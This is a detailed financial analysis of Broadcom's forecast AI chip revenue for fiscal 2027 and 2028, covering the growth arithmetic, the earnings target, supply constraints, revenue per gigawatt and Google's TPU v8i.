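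Whether customers can pay is mainly a question about Anthropic and OpenAI. Tan described the other four XPU customers as financially secure enough to fund their own purchases. "Who pays for the chips and who bears the risk" covers the financing that Broadcom has helped arrange for Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How fast revenue has to grow

AI revenue doubles in each of the two years, but the quarterly growth needed is very different. Broadcom expects to start from $21.7 billion in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026. If revenue then grows by the same percentage *g* every quarter, fiscal 2027 reaches $115 billion when

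21.7 × [(1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)² + (1 + *g*)³ + (1 + *g*)⁴] = 115

The solution is about 12% a quarter. Fiscal 2027 would end with a quarter of $33.6 billion. Starting from there, the same calculation for $230 billion in fiscal 2028 gives about 23% a quarter. In billions of dollars, the path looks like this:

| Quarter | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24.2 | 41.3 |
| Second | 27.0 | 50.6 |
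| Third | 30.1 | 62.1 |
| Fourth | 33.6 | 76.1 |
| Full year | 115 | 230 |

The forecast of $115 billion for 2027 is modest by Broadcom's recent standards. AI revenue grew by $5.9 billion, or 54%, from the previous quarter in the third quarter, and Broadcom expects it to grow by another $5 billion, or 30%, to $21.7 billion in the fourth. Four more quarters at that level would bring in $87 billion, three-quarters of the 2027 forecast. To reach the rest, Broadcom would have to raise its quarterly AI revenue by between $2.5 billion and $3.5 billion each quarter, less than in either of those quarters.

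The $230 billion forecast for fiscal 2028 is much harder to meet. Four quarters at $33.6 billion would bring in only about $135 billion, so the other $95 billion would have to come from growth within the year. Quarterly increases would start at almost $8 billion and reach $14 billion by the end of the year, well over twice Broadcom's largest quarterly increase so far.

Growth probably won't be this even. Tan agreed in June that shipments in 2027 would be weighted toward the second half, which would make the 2028 forecast somewhat easier to reach. If the $115 billion for fiscal 2027 were split into quarters of $23 billion, $25 billion, $30 billion and $37 billion, fiscal 2028 would need about 18% growth a quarter instead of 23%.

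For this reason, Broadcom's guidance for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which it will presumably give on December 9, is only a partial test of the forecast. A figure around $24 billion would fit the even path, but a slightly lower one wouldn't show that Broadcom was likely to miss the forecast, because Tan expects a stronger second half.

A shipping delay reduces a year's revenue more when sales are growing faster. If every shipment on the even path slipped by three months from the start of fiscal 2027, that year's revenue would be about $103 billion, or 10% below the forecast. Fiscal 2028 revenue would be about $188 billion, which is $42 billion or 18% below the forecast, even if no customer canceled an order.

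### The target of $30 a share

Tan also said Broadcom was "very much on target to exceed $30 in earnings per share in fiscal 2028". SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) gave the year as fiscal 2027, which can't be right. Earning $30 a share would take about $179 billion of operating income, and Broadcom's AI forecast implies only about $165 billion of total revenue for fiscal 2027.

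The $179 billion is calculated backward from the target of $30 a share. Broadcom expects to have about 4.94 billion shares by its non-GAAP count, before any further buybacks, so $30 a share means net income of $148 billion. At the current non-GAAP tax rate of 16%, that requires $176 billion before tax. Interest payments, less other income, add about $2.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, which brings the total to about $179 billion. This assumes that Tan meant non-GAAP earnings, which he did not specify. Results so far and the fourth-quarter guidance imply non-GAAP earnings of about $11.60 a share for fiscal 2026.

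Broadcom's non-AI chips and software should bring in about $48 billion in fiscal 2026. If they bring in the same amount in fiscal 2028, total revenue will be about $278 billion, and Broadcom will need an operating margin of about 64% to earn $179 billion in operating income. If they instead hold the slightly higher pace of the fourth-quarter guidance, about $52 billion a year, the required margin will be a little over 63%.

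Both figures are below the third quarter's 68% margin and the 66% that Broadcom guided to for the fourth. A margin of 66% in fiscal 2028 would produce about $31 a share, and 68% about $32. Broadcom could therefore reach the target even if its margin fell by a few points.

Broadcom's margins may be slightly too low to reach $30 a share. The 60% operating margin in the previous section's example, based on a 60% gross margin on added AI revenue, would produce only about $28. With the other assumptions unchanged, reaching $30 would require a gross margin of about 66% on that added revenue.

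Buybacks could also close the gap if they cut Broadcom's average share count in fiscal 2028 by about 5%. At the $327.08 closing price that EconoTimes reported on December 1, those shares would cost about $86 billion, roughly ten times what the company spent on repurchases in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. Broadcom might be able to afford this if AI revenue grows as forecast, since it generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter.

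The earnings target depends even more on the timing of shipments. At a 60% margin, every $10 billion of AI revenue delayed beyond fiscal 2028 lowers that year's earnings by about $1 a share. A three-month delay along the even path would reduce them by more than $4 a share.

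## Chip supply and data center sites

Broadcom's shipments can slip if a part runs short or a customer has nowhere to install the chips. Tan told analysts in September that Broadcom had secured its parts for fiscal 2027 and 2028. Broadcom relies mostly on other companies to provide the data centers.

### What Broadcom has secured

Tan did not define "secured" on the call. In the chip industry, it can mean anything from an informal promise of capacity to a contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price. Much of Broadcom's supply seems to be at the firm end of that range. Its 10-Q for the quarter ended May 3, 2026 lists $128.1 billion of purchase commitments, almost all for fiscal 2027 and 2028 (Broadcom, 2026).

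These are unconditional, legally binding purchase agreements, mainly for inventory. They set fixed or minimum quantities, price terms and rough timing. The total excludes agreements that Broadcom can cancel without penalty and those with a year or less to run, so it includes only $22 million for the rest of fiscal 2026.

Commitments on this scale are new. OpenCapital's data series *Unrecorded Unconditional Purchase Obligation* lists Broadcom's commitments at $235 million in the third quarter of 2025. Part of the increase is probably due to longer contracts, since the total excludes agreements that end within a year.

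How much of the forecast these commitments could cover depends on the gross margin of AI chips. If it is 60%, as estimated earlier for the sales Broadcom added in the third quarter, parts and manufacturing would cost 40 cents per dollar of revenue.

| $ billion | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue forecast | 115 | 230 | 345 |
| Cost at a 60% gross margin | 46 | 92 | 138 |
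| Purchase commitments on May 3 | 55.2 | 72.9 | 128.1 |
| Commitments as a share of cost | 120% | 79% | 93% |

The 2027 commitments exceed the estimated cost partly because chips take months to make, so some of what Broadcom buys late in fiscal 2027 will go into products it sells in fiscal 2028. Some of the purchases may also go into non-AI chips. Even so, the totals are close enough to make Tan's claim believable, especially since Broadcom was still working on its 2028 supply in June, a month after the date of these figures. But if expensive memory pushed the gross margin down to 50%, the same commitments would cover only about three-quarters of the cost.

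The 10-Q defines the commitments as Broadcom's obligations to its suppliers. A contract with set quantities and dates normally also obliges the supplier to deliver, but the note on commitments doesn't name the suppliers or give the penalty for late delivery, and compensation wouldn't replace missing chips.

Broadcom also takes a risk, because it may well have promised to buy parts for chips that no customer has firmly ordered. At a 60% margin, $128 billion of parts would go into about $320 billion of products. That is nearly five times the estimated $67 billion minimum for its order backlog, though the true backlog is larger. Broadcom might be able to use spare memory in another customer's accelerator, but a finished custom chip usually has only one possible buyer.

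### Wafers and advanced packaging

TSMC, which makes Broadcom's AI chips, is also a leading supplier of advanced packaging, the step that joins computing chips and memory. In its chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) method, TSMC mounts the chips side by side on an interposer, a thin layer whose fine wiring carries data between them, and then attaches the assembly to a substrate. A shortage of either wafers or packaging capacity delays the finished accelerator.

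Both should stay tight through 2027 and 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026), which doesn't attribute that expectation to anyone. The article also lists printed circuit boards among the parts that limit Broadcom's supply. TSMC is expanding in Arizona and has named Broadcom among the customers whose demand is driving the project. In July, TSMC raised its planned US investment by $100 billion to $265 billion. But advanced chip factories take years to build and equip, so the plants it added in July will add little to the supply of chips Broadcom ships by October 2028.

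Broadcom is also adding packaging capacity outside TSMC. Han (2026) reported in *Powertech and Broadcom expand AI ASIC push with US$400M Singapore FOPLP venture* that the board of Powertech, a Taiwanese packaging company, had approved a $400 million joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore. The venture will package chips on large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. Rectangular packages waste less space on a panel than on a wafer, especially when the packages are large.

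On the September call, Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked whether any XPU would use Broadcom's Singapore capacity, apparently including its alternative to CoWoS. Tan answered only about substrates, so it is unclear whether the forecasts include any panel packaging.

Nvidia wants capacity from the same industry. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, reported billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. Nvidia has reserved the added supply, which is due from 2027 through 2028. If Broadcom's own contracts are as firm as they look, Nvidia's deals make it harder for Broadcom to beat its forecasts but shouldn't stop it from meeting them.

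### Substrates and the Singapore plant

AI accelerators need unusually large substrates with many layers of wiring. A defect in one layer can ruin the whole substrate, so manufacturers can't raise output quickly. Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan are among the main producers. Kawwas, Broadcom's semiconductor chief, described the industry as "constrained by substrate shortages" when the company opened its own substrate plant in September.

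The plant is in Singapore and belongs to Advanced Substrate Technologies, a joint venture with the Japanese company TOPPAN. Evertiq's *Broadcom and TOPPAN JV opens FC-BGA substrate plant in Singapore* (2026) reported that the plant covers about 95,000 square meters and opened three months early. Broadcom is already TOPPAN's largest customer for this kind of substrate. The venture aims to start high-value manufacturing by late 2026, which fits Tan's plan to bring the plant into use in fiscal 2027.

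Tan said the plant would address "a key part of our supply bottlenecks". Broadcom didn't give the plant's production capacity in its announcement, as Evertiq noted, so outsiders can't work out how many accelerators it could support. Tan also didn't say whether the forecasts already include the plant's output. If they do, a slow start could reduce 2027 shipments; otherwise, the plant could help Broadcom ship more than $115 billion.

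### Memory

Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Tan didn't say which of them supply Broadcom or how much memory it has secured.

AI servers also need system memory, the ordinary memory that their main processors use. Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply it, so customers have to find their own. CRN's statement that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers can only refer to system memory, since HBM is part of the accelerator package that Broadcom sells.

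Manufacturers make HBM and system memory from the same type of wafer. Micron has said that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary memory, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for system memory. Memory prices were still rising in early September, although HP's finance chief expected the increases to slow, according to a CRN headline.

A shortage of system memory wouldn't stop Broadcom from delivering accelerators, but it could leave a customer with racks it can't use, and the customer might then ask to delay its next delivery.

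### Lasers and capital spending

Every optical link between racks needs a laser, and Broadcom makes three kinds. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) combines a laser with a modulator, which varies the light to encode data. A continuous-wave laser emits a steady beam, and a separate modulator encodes the data. Vertical-cavity surface-emitting lasers (VCSELs) are cheaper and serve shorter links.

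Tan said demand for EMLs and continuous-wave lasers was "fast surpassing supply" across the industry. Kawwas said Broadcom was more than tripling its laser factories in the United States and Singapore year on year, and would add significantly more capacity over the next two years. Broadcom has more direct control over its laser supply than over wafers or HBM because it makes the lasers itself. Without a starting figure, it's impossible to tell whether the expansion will be enough.

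Kawwas linked the factory work to Broadcom's higher capital spending. The company forecast $1.4 billion for the fourth quarter, up from $532 million in the third. That is still only 4% of expected revenue and small compared with the $128 billion of purchase commitments. Most of the extra supply has to come from other companies' factories.

### Land, power and shell

Before a customer can run AI chips, it needs a site, an electricity supply and a building, which the industry calls "land, power and shell." Power can take the longest. A large site may need a new substation, transmission lines or its own generators, and the utility has to confirm that the grid can carry the load.

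If a large site takes between 18 months and two years to build and connect, construction has to start between May and November 2026 for the site to be ready in May 2028. A site started now, in December 2026, would be ready between June and December 2028, late in fiscal 2028 or after it ends in October. On the even growth path in the previous section, about 60% of fiscal 2028 revenue comes in the last two quarters, from May to October, so many of the sites for those chips should already be under construction.

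Actual building times vary a lot, and a company can be much faster if it moves into an existing building. Broadcom's substrate plant, a different kind of project, took two and a half years from groundbreaking to opening, even though it opened early.

Tan told analysts that Broadcom checks how much land, power and building shell each customer has before it counts on a deployment. Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked whether this was the largest constraint for fiscal 2027. According to StatementDog's transcript, Tan answered that it is more than a big concern because it dictates when capacity becomes available. He did not rank it above silicon, substrates or memory, and said any of them might become the bottleneck at different times.

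Tan also raised the possibility that Broadcom would ship chips that customers couldn't deploy on time, so his forecasts assume less than the customers' full plans. That is sensible, but Broadcom gets much of its information about sites from its customers, who may be waiting for another company. Tan acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI still use other companies' cloud services to run their models. News of a contractor's delay might therefore go through the cloud company and then the AI lab before it reaches Broadcom.

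In November 2025, a delay of this kind led the cloud provider CoreWeave to cut its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion, a drop of about 3% at the midpoint. An outside developer was behind schedule on a data center. CoreWeave said the affected customer had agreed to a later schedule and that the contract's total value was unchanged. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked enough buildings with power.

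Both examples are a year old, so they are weak evidence about conditions in 2028. Broadcom is also less exposed than CoreWeave because it books revenue on delivery, while CoreWeave earns money only once its computers are running. Still, Broadcom's customers have good reasons not to stockpile accelerators for long, since idle chips earn nothing and lose value as newer ones appear.

### What could lower or raise the forecasts

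Late data center sites are the most likely physical reason for Broadcom to miss its forecast, especially in fiscal 2028. If unfinished buildings delayed 25% of the shipments due in the final quarter of that year, AI revenue for the year would be about $19 billion, or 8%, below the forecast. Customers would probably still buy those chips in fiscal 2029, but Broadcom would have to keep paying for parts in the meantime. Its commitments for fiscal 2028 average about $18 billion a quarter, four times the $4.5 billion of inventory it held at the end of the third quarter of fiscal 2026, so even a short delay could tie up a lot of cash.

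Tan said he would raise the $115 billion outlook for fiscal 2027 if Broadcom could get more supply. Extra substrates from Singapore would help only if TSMC had enough wafers and packaging capacity to match, and if the memory makers had enough HBM. Wafers take three to four months to make, before packaging and testing, so TSMC would have to start any extra ones by about early summer 2027 for the chips to count toward fiscal 2027. In fiscal 2028, extra parts would keep raising revenue only if customers also had more data center sites ready.

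## How gigawatts turn into revenue

On the call, Hock Tan forecast Broadcom's AI revenue in dollars but described most of its customers' plans in gigawatts. Dividing the forecasts by those plans gives about $11.5 billion of revenue per gigawatt, but Tan said the figure was $20 billion to $30 billion.

### The capacity Tan described

These are the plans Tan went through in September, in gigawatts:

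| Customer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 more | 10 more | Ironwood in 2026, TPU v8i in 2027 |
| OpenAI | – | 1.3 | over 5 | Jalapeño, joined by its successor in 2028 |
| Meta | – | no yearly figure | 3 in total through 2028 | Three generations of MTIA |
| Google | – | dollars only | dollars only | Successive generations of TPUs |
| Two unnamed customers | – | – | – | – |

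For Google, Tan said only that Broadcom plans to deliver "multi-tens of billions of dollars" of TPUs a year under a long-term agreement. That could mean anything from $20 billion to $90 billion, which is too wide a range to convert into a useful number of gigawatts.

Anthropic and OpenAI account for 6.3 gigawatts in 2027 and at least 15 in 2028. Adding all of Meta's 3 gigawatts gives about 24. Tan put the total for all six customers at 30 gigawatts over the two years, which leaves about 6 for Google and the two unnamed customers together.

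Meta's plans have become more specific since the spring. On Broadcom's March earnings call, Tan rejected analysts' reports that Meta was scaling back its custom chips, according to the live blog *Live Earnings Analysis* (Bleeker, 2026). He said the MTIA program was "alive and well" and would reach multiple gigawatts "in '27 and beyond". In September he said Broadcom would deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027. Production shipments would start in the August-to-October quarter with a chip for inference and for the systems that recommend posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram.

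Three generations in about 16 months is a fast schedule. At the power ratings given earlier, 3 gigawatts would run 2.5 million MTIA 400 chips or about 1.8 million MTIA 500 chips, before allowing for cooling and networking. Tan didn't say how the 3 gigawatts divide between years or generations.

### Contracted, shipped, installed and running

Broadcom books revenue from a gigawatt of AI capacity when it ships the chips, which is the second of four stages. Capacity is contracted when the customer commits to take it, as OpenAI has with its 1.3 gigawatts for 2027. It is shipped when Broadcom hands over the chips, installed when the chips are in racks in a building with power and cooling, and running when they are training models or answering requests. The customer starts earning money from the capacity only once it is running.

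Tan referred to more than one of these stages on the call. He said Anthropic would "deploy" 5 gigawatts in 2027, which sounds like installed capacity. He also said Broadcom had line of sight to "deliver" 10 more in 2028, which sounds like shipments. Broadcom hasn't disclosed contracts for much of the 2028 capacity, so "planned" is the safest word for the table as a whole.

### Rasgon's question and Tan's two answers

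Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon added up the plans on the September call and got roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Dividing the revenue forecasts by those totals gave $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. Rasgon said a competitor had suggested about $40 billion, and asked whether the lower figure was right for Broadcom's "content", meaning the value of its products in each gigawatt.

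Tan agreed with the gigawatt count but said that the 30 gigawatts might not all go into production within the two fiscal years. On the price, he replied that a custom chip costs less than half as much as a GPU, a claim that a later section examines. He told Rasgon, "You made my point exactly," apparently accepting $11 billion to $12 billion as proof that his chips are cheap.

In the last question of the call, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how revenue per gigawatt would change with new generations of XPU. Tan said Broadcom was seeing "$20 to $30 billion per gigawatt" and expected the figure to stay in that range. The call then ended, so no analyst could ask how this fitted with his answer to Rasgon.

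The two answers are far apart, as the arithmetic shows:

| | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue forecast | $115 billion | $230 billion | $345 billion |
| Customers' plans | about 10 GW | about 20 GW | about 30 GW |
| Revenue per gigawatt | $11.5 billion | $11.5 billion | $11.5 billion |
| Capacity the forecast pays for at $20 billion per gigawatt | 5.8 GW | 11.5 GW | 17.3 GW |
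| Capacity the forecast pays for at $30 billion per gigawatt | 3.8 GW | 7.7 GW | 11.5 GW |
| Plans of Anthropic and OpenAI alone | 6.3 GW | 15 GW | 21.3 GW |
| Their cost at $20 billion per gigawatt | $126 billion | $300 billion | $426 billion |

Even at the bottom of Tan's range, Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans would bring in more than Broadcom's entire AI forecast in both years. That leaves no room for revenue from Google, Meta, the two unnamed customers, or the switches Broadcom sells for clusters of other companies' GPUs. Those switches count as AI revenue but aren't part of the 30 gigawatts.

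The problem goes back at least to March. According to Bleeker, Rasgon then counted eight or nine gigawatts for 2027: three for Anthropic, one for OpenAI, two for Meta and at least three for Google, plus a few others. He assumed about $20 billion per gigawatt, or as much as $180 billion in total, while Tan was forecasting "significantly in excess of $100 billion". Tan said the total was close to 10 gigawatts and that revenue per gigawatt varied between customers, "sometimes quite dramatically". In Bleeker's text, Tan also tells Rasgon, "It's so far from the dollars you are talking about." The quotation is probably missing a "not", since Tan had just said Rasgon was right.

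The gigawatt totals are rough. Between March and September, Anthropic's plan for 2027 grew from over 3 gigawatts to 5, and OpenAI's from over 1 to 1.3, yet the total for all customers stayed at about 10. Either the other four customers' plans shrank from roughly 6 gigawatts to less than 4, or the March total was not very precise.

### Could Tan have misspoken?

The simplest explanation would be a transcription error, and the transcripts do contain some. StatementDog's transcript has "won't ship $350 billion", but *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) has "we will ship $350 billion", and CRN also quotes it that way. "We will" is therefore probably correct, though written accounts alone can't confirm it.

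In both transcripts, however, Tan gives the same range of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt twice in one answer, so a simple slip is unlikely. He could have confused it with a figure from earlier in the call, when he said AI labs might earn $30 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt. But he called the range "our content" and explained it in terms of chip prices and chip power, so he seems to have meant Broadcom's own sales.

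He also meant to say 30 gigawatts. He repeated the number several times in his answer to Rasgon and said it covered all six customers.

### Delays and the fiscal calendar

Tan's explanation was that some data centers won't be ready in time. For the forecasts to fit his price range, 43% to 62% of the planned capacity would have to ship after October 2028. Because planned capacity roughly doubles each year, delaying the entire program by 10 to 17 months would have about the same effect.

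Delays of that size are possible because data centers take a long time to build. But Tan said he expected "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts, which suggests more than 17, and certainly more than 11.5. He also said that OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts were on track and that he expected Anthropic's 5 gigawatts for 2027, without mentioning any reduction.

The difference between fiscal and calendar years explains very little. If customers' plans refer to calendar years, shifting Broadcom's revenue by two months to match would raise it by about 12%, to roughly $387 billion. At $20 billion per gigawatt, that corresponds to about 19 gigawatts.

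This small adjustment may still be too large, because customers need time to install chips after delivery. If that takes two months, chips that start running in December 2028 will have shipped in October, within the fiscal year, and no adjustment is needed.

### Chips, racks and double counting

The price range might refer to complete racks, while the forecasts cover only chips. In March, Brett Simpson of Arete asked what the 2027 forecast included and where rack revenue fitted in. Tan answered that the forecast was almost entirely chips: XPUs, switches and the signal processors used in optical links. If a gigawatt of racks costs $20 billion to $30 billion, chips worth $11.5 billion would make up 38% to 58% of the price, which is not implausible.

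But if Broadcom sold the racks, it would have to record the rest of the money as revenue. Thirty gigawatts at that price would bring in $600 billion to $900 billion, and nothing in Tan's earnings target for fiscal 2028 suggests sales on that scale. If another company sells the racks, the extra equipment doesn't count as Broadcom's content.

Broadcom more plausibly sells a mixture, perhaps racks to one customer and bare chips to another, which would fit Tan's remark in March that revenue per gigawatt varies dramatically. But an average of $11.5 billion per gigawatt would still require some customers to pay much less than $20 billion, so his range couldn't apply to all of them.

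Double counting also seemed possible, because a TPU in a Google data center could serve Anthropic's models. Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked whether the 10 gigawatts for 2028 covered both companies, and Tan said they were just for Anthropic. Even without Google, Meta and the two unnamed customers, the total would be 21.3 gigawatts, which is still too high.

One kind of double counting would nearly solve the puzzle. If Anthropic's 10 gigawatts and OpenAI's 5 were running totals for the end of 2028 instead of additions during that year, the two labs would receive about 14 gigawatts over 2027 and 2028 combined. At $20 billion per gigawatt, that comes to $280 billion, leaving $65 billion for all other customers.

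But Tan called Anthropic's 10 gigawatts "incremental". Amie Thuener, the chief financial officer, said Broadcom's financing platform was meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for the two labs by the end of 2028. The yearly figures add up to 22.3 gigawatts but would reach only 15 if they were running totals, so they must be additions.

Different definitions of a gigawatt may also explain part of the gap. A site's total power includes cooling and electrical losses, while a chip supplier may count only the power that reaches the computers. Even at $20 billion, this difference would close the gap only if more than 40% of the site's power went to something other than computing, and the share is far lower in large new data centers.

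### What Broadcom's sales in 2026 suggest

Fiscal 2026 is a better test because most of its revenue is already known. Broadcom expects $58 billion of AI revenue for the year, which would correspond to about 5 gigawatts at $11.5 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's deployment accounts for 1 gigawatt, and the other 4 would have gone mostly to Google, Meta and the two unnamed customers.

Rasgon's count for 2027 leaves only about 3.7 gigawatts for those same customers, so their purchases would have to fall. But Tan expects Google's purchases to grow, and in March he expected shipments to two of the smaller customers to more than double in 2027. At $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, the 2026 total would be only 1.9 to 2.9 gigawatts, so all of them could buy more in 2027.

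If the $21 billion of orders Anthropic placed in fiscal 2025 covered the 1 gigawatt of Ironwood it is deploying in 2026, the price per gigawatt also falls within Tan's range. Broadcom hasn't said that the orders and the deployment match exactly, and the price may have included racks.

This evidence is indirect, but it makes Tan's range believable for what Broadcom sells today. The dollar forecasts also have some support. Broadcom's $128 billion of purchase commitments would cover most of the parts for $345 billion of AI chips, though far too little for $600 billion. The 30-gigawatt figure is therefore the weakest, and Tan presented it as what customers would take if everything were ready.

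If his price holds, Broadcom's forecasts imply shipments of about 12 to 17 gigawatts over the two fiscal years, with no more than 6 in fiscal 2027. Anthropic could receive its full 5 gigawatts that year only if Broadcom shipped very little to anyone else. The rest of the 30 gigawatts would be worth at least $255 billion in later sales, if the customers still wanted the chips.

Alternatively, revenue per gigawatt could fall sharply next year, for instance if Anthropic stops buying racks from Broadcom and buys only chips. Customers could then get most of their planned capacity, but Tan would have been wrong to say that revenue per gigawatt would stay between $20 billion and $30 billion.

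Coverage of the call did little to resolve this. INDmoney reported both the 30 gigawatts and the price range without multiplying them. In China, 华尔街见闻's *博通电话会最关键的一个问题* called Rasgon's challenge the most important question of the call but did not answer it. Broadcom could resolve much of the confusion on December 9 by saying how many gigawatts it shipped in fiscal 2026. A figure near 2 or 3 would support Tan's range, and one near 5 would support Rasgon's calculation.

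### How the figures compare

Outside estimates are scarce, and those that exist measure different things. All of the following are in billions of dollars per gigawatt:

| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Rasgon's estimate in March | about 20 | Broadcom's content |
| Tan's March forecast divided by 10 gigawatts | over 10 | Broadcom's AI revenue |
| Tan's September forecasts divided by 30 gigawatts | 11.5 | Broadcom's AI revenue |
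| Tan's range in September | 20–30 | Broadcom's content |
| A competitor's figure, as cited by Rasgon | about 40 | The competitor's content |
| First financing for Anthropic | 35 | Money raised for a 1-gigawatt deployment |

Rasgon's $20 billion is the only independent estimate of Broadcom's share, and it matches the bottom of Tan's range. The competitor is presumably Nvidia, as Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) understood the question. Nvidia's systems include processors, networking and other equipment that Broadcom doesn't always supply, so the gap between $40 billion and Broadcom's figures partly reflects how much of the system each company sells.

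The $35 billion financing also fits Tan's range better than it fits the $11.5 billion figure. At $11.5 billion, Broadcom's chips would account for only a third of the money raised, and the rest would have to go to other equipment or costs.

### Why revenue per gigawatt may stay stable

Rakesh had asked how revenue per gigawatt would improve as Broadcom's chips advanced. Tan answered that each new XPU costs more but also uses more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt. Revenue per gigawatt is the price of a chip divided by the power it draws, times a billion watts. At Tan's figure of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, Broadcom collects $20 to $30 per watt.

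At $25 a watt, for example, Broadcom would receive $30,000 for each of Meta's 1,200-watt MTIA 400 chips and $42,500 for each 1,700-watt MTIA 500, including the networking sold with them. A gigawatt can power fewer MTIA 500s, so Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would be $25 billion with either chip. These prices are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the power that cooling and other equipment need.

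The customer still gains from the newer chip. If a gigawatt costs the same but does 18% more arithmetic, as Meta's specifications imply, each unit of computing is about 15% cheaper.

Price and power may not rise at the same rate. Memory costs could push the price up faster than power. If the MTIA 500 in this example sold for $48,000, revenue per gigawatt would rise to about $28 billion, but much of the extra $3 billion would go to the memory makers. A large customer with a second supplier could instead bargain the price down while the chip's power kept rising.

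If Tan is right that revenue per gigawatt will hold steady, Broadcom will have to ship twice as many gigawatts of chips in fiscal 2028 as in fiscal 2027 to double its AI revenue, even if each chip costs more. Its customers will need about twice as much new electricity supply to run them.

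## The TPU v8i and its two buyers, Google and Anthropic

Half of the 30 gigawatts that Broadcom's customers plan for 2027 and 2028 is for Anthropic, which will run its models on chips Google designed. Tan named the TPU v8i, the inference chip in Google's eighth TPU generation, as the chip Anthropic will use in 2027. Google is also buying the v8i, and as of the September call Tan had reported shipments only to Google.

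### What the v8i is for

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again, along with the key-value cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. The arithmetic for one token is quick, so an inference chip can easily spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

Google therefore gave the v8i more memory and less arithmetic capacity than its training chip, the v8t. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the specifications for both. In the table, SRAM is the small, very fast memory on the chip. A pod is a group of chips that Google links closely enough to work on one task.

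| | Ironwood (v7) | TPU v8i | TPU v8t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training and inference | Inference and post-training | Pre-training |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 190 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | – | 8,601 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s |
| SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB | 128 MB |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | – | 10.1 quadrillion | 12.6 quadrillion |
| Largest pod | 9,216 chips | 1,152 chips | 9,600 chips |

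The Ironwood memory figure is calculated from Creative Strategies' *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck*, which gives a total of about 49 terabytes for a group of 256 chips. The v8i has about 50% more memory per chip than Ironwood. Google showed at the Hot Chips conference in August that the v8i is physically larger than the v8t and has eight stacks of memory instead of six, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The additional memory fits Thuener's explanation that memory is diluting Broadcom's gross margin.

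The v8i also connects its chips differently from earlier TPUs. Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which send each token to a few specialized parts of the model. Those parts sit on different chips, so any chip may need to reach any other. In earlier TPUs and the v8t, each chip connects to its neighbors in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so each line of chips forms a ring. With 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid, a message travels at most halfway around each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. Google's new layout for the v8i, Boardfly, connects chips in small groups and links the groups directly, which cuts the maximum to seven steps.

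Google built the TPU v8i for post-training as well as inference. In post-training, a trained model improves by producing many answers and learning from their scores. Most of that work is generating text, so an AI lab can use the same chips to serve customers and to improve its next model.

Google claims that the v8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar than Ironwood and up to twice the performance per watt. At the full 80%, the same work would cost 44% less, but that figure applies mainly to large mixture-of-experts models that have to respond quickly. Tan considers the v8i at least comparable to Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPU.

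### What Broadcom has shipped

Tan said Broadcom began production shipments of the v8i to Google between May and July 2026, according to StatementDog's transcript. He expected to "ramp up high volume shipments" to Google from August to October. Anthropic was to receive more Ironwood chips in those months and the v8i in 2027. Tan didn't say how many v8i chips Broadcom had shipped or expected to ship, or give revenue for them, so the December 9 results will be the first chance to learn whether shipments to Google increased as he expected.

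In November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed the v8i as "coming soon", while cloud customers could already rent Ironwood. This doesn't contradict Tan, because Google has to install the chips before customers can rent them, and it may well keep the early ones for its own services.

The same page lists two newer members of the generation. The 8tx is for confidential inference, such as governments running models on sensitive data. The 8i Max has twice the computing power, SRAM and memory bandwidth of the v8i and fits twice the silicon into the same rack space. Most of the order cut that Ming-Chi Kuo reported in November was for the 8i Max.

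### Who designs which chip

Tan told analysts that Broadcom was shipping the v8i "ahead of the MediaTek version v8t", although work on the v8t had started earlier. He cited this as evidence of how hard such chips are to develop.

Several news outlets reverse the two suppliers. Wccftech's *Google Splits TPUv8 Strategy Into Two Chips* and heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* assign the inference chip to MediaTek and the training chip to Broadcom. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) instead assigns the v8t to MediaTek, and TrendForce also links MediaTek to that chip. The confusion may come from the code name Zebrafish, which Wccftech and Counterpoint both use for MediaTek's chip, though Wccftech applies it to the v8i and Counterpoint to the v8t.

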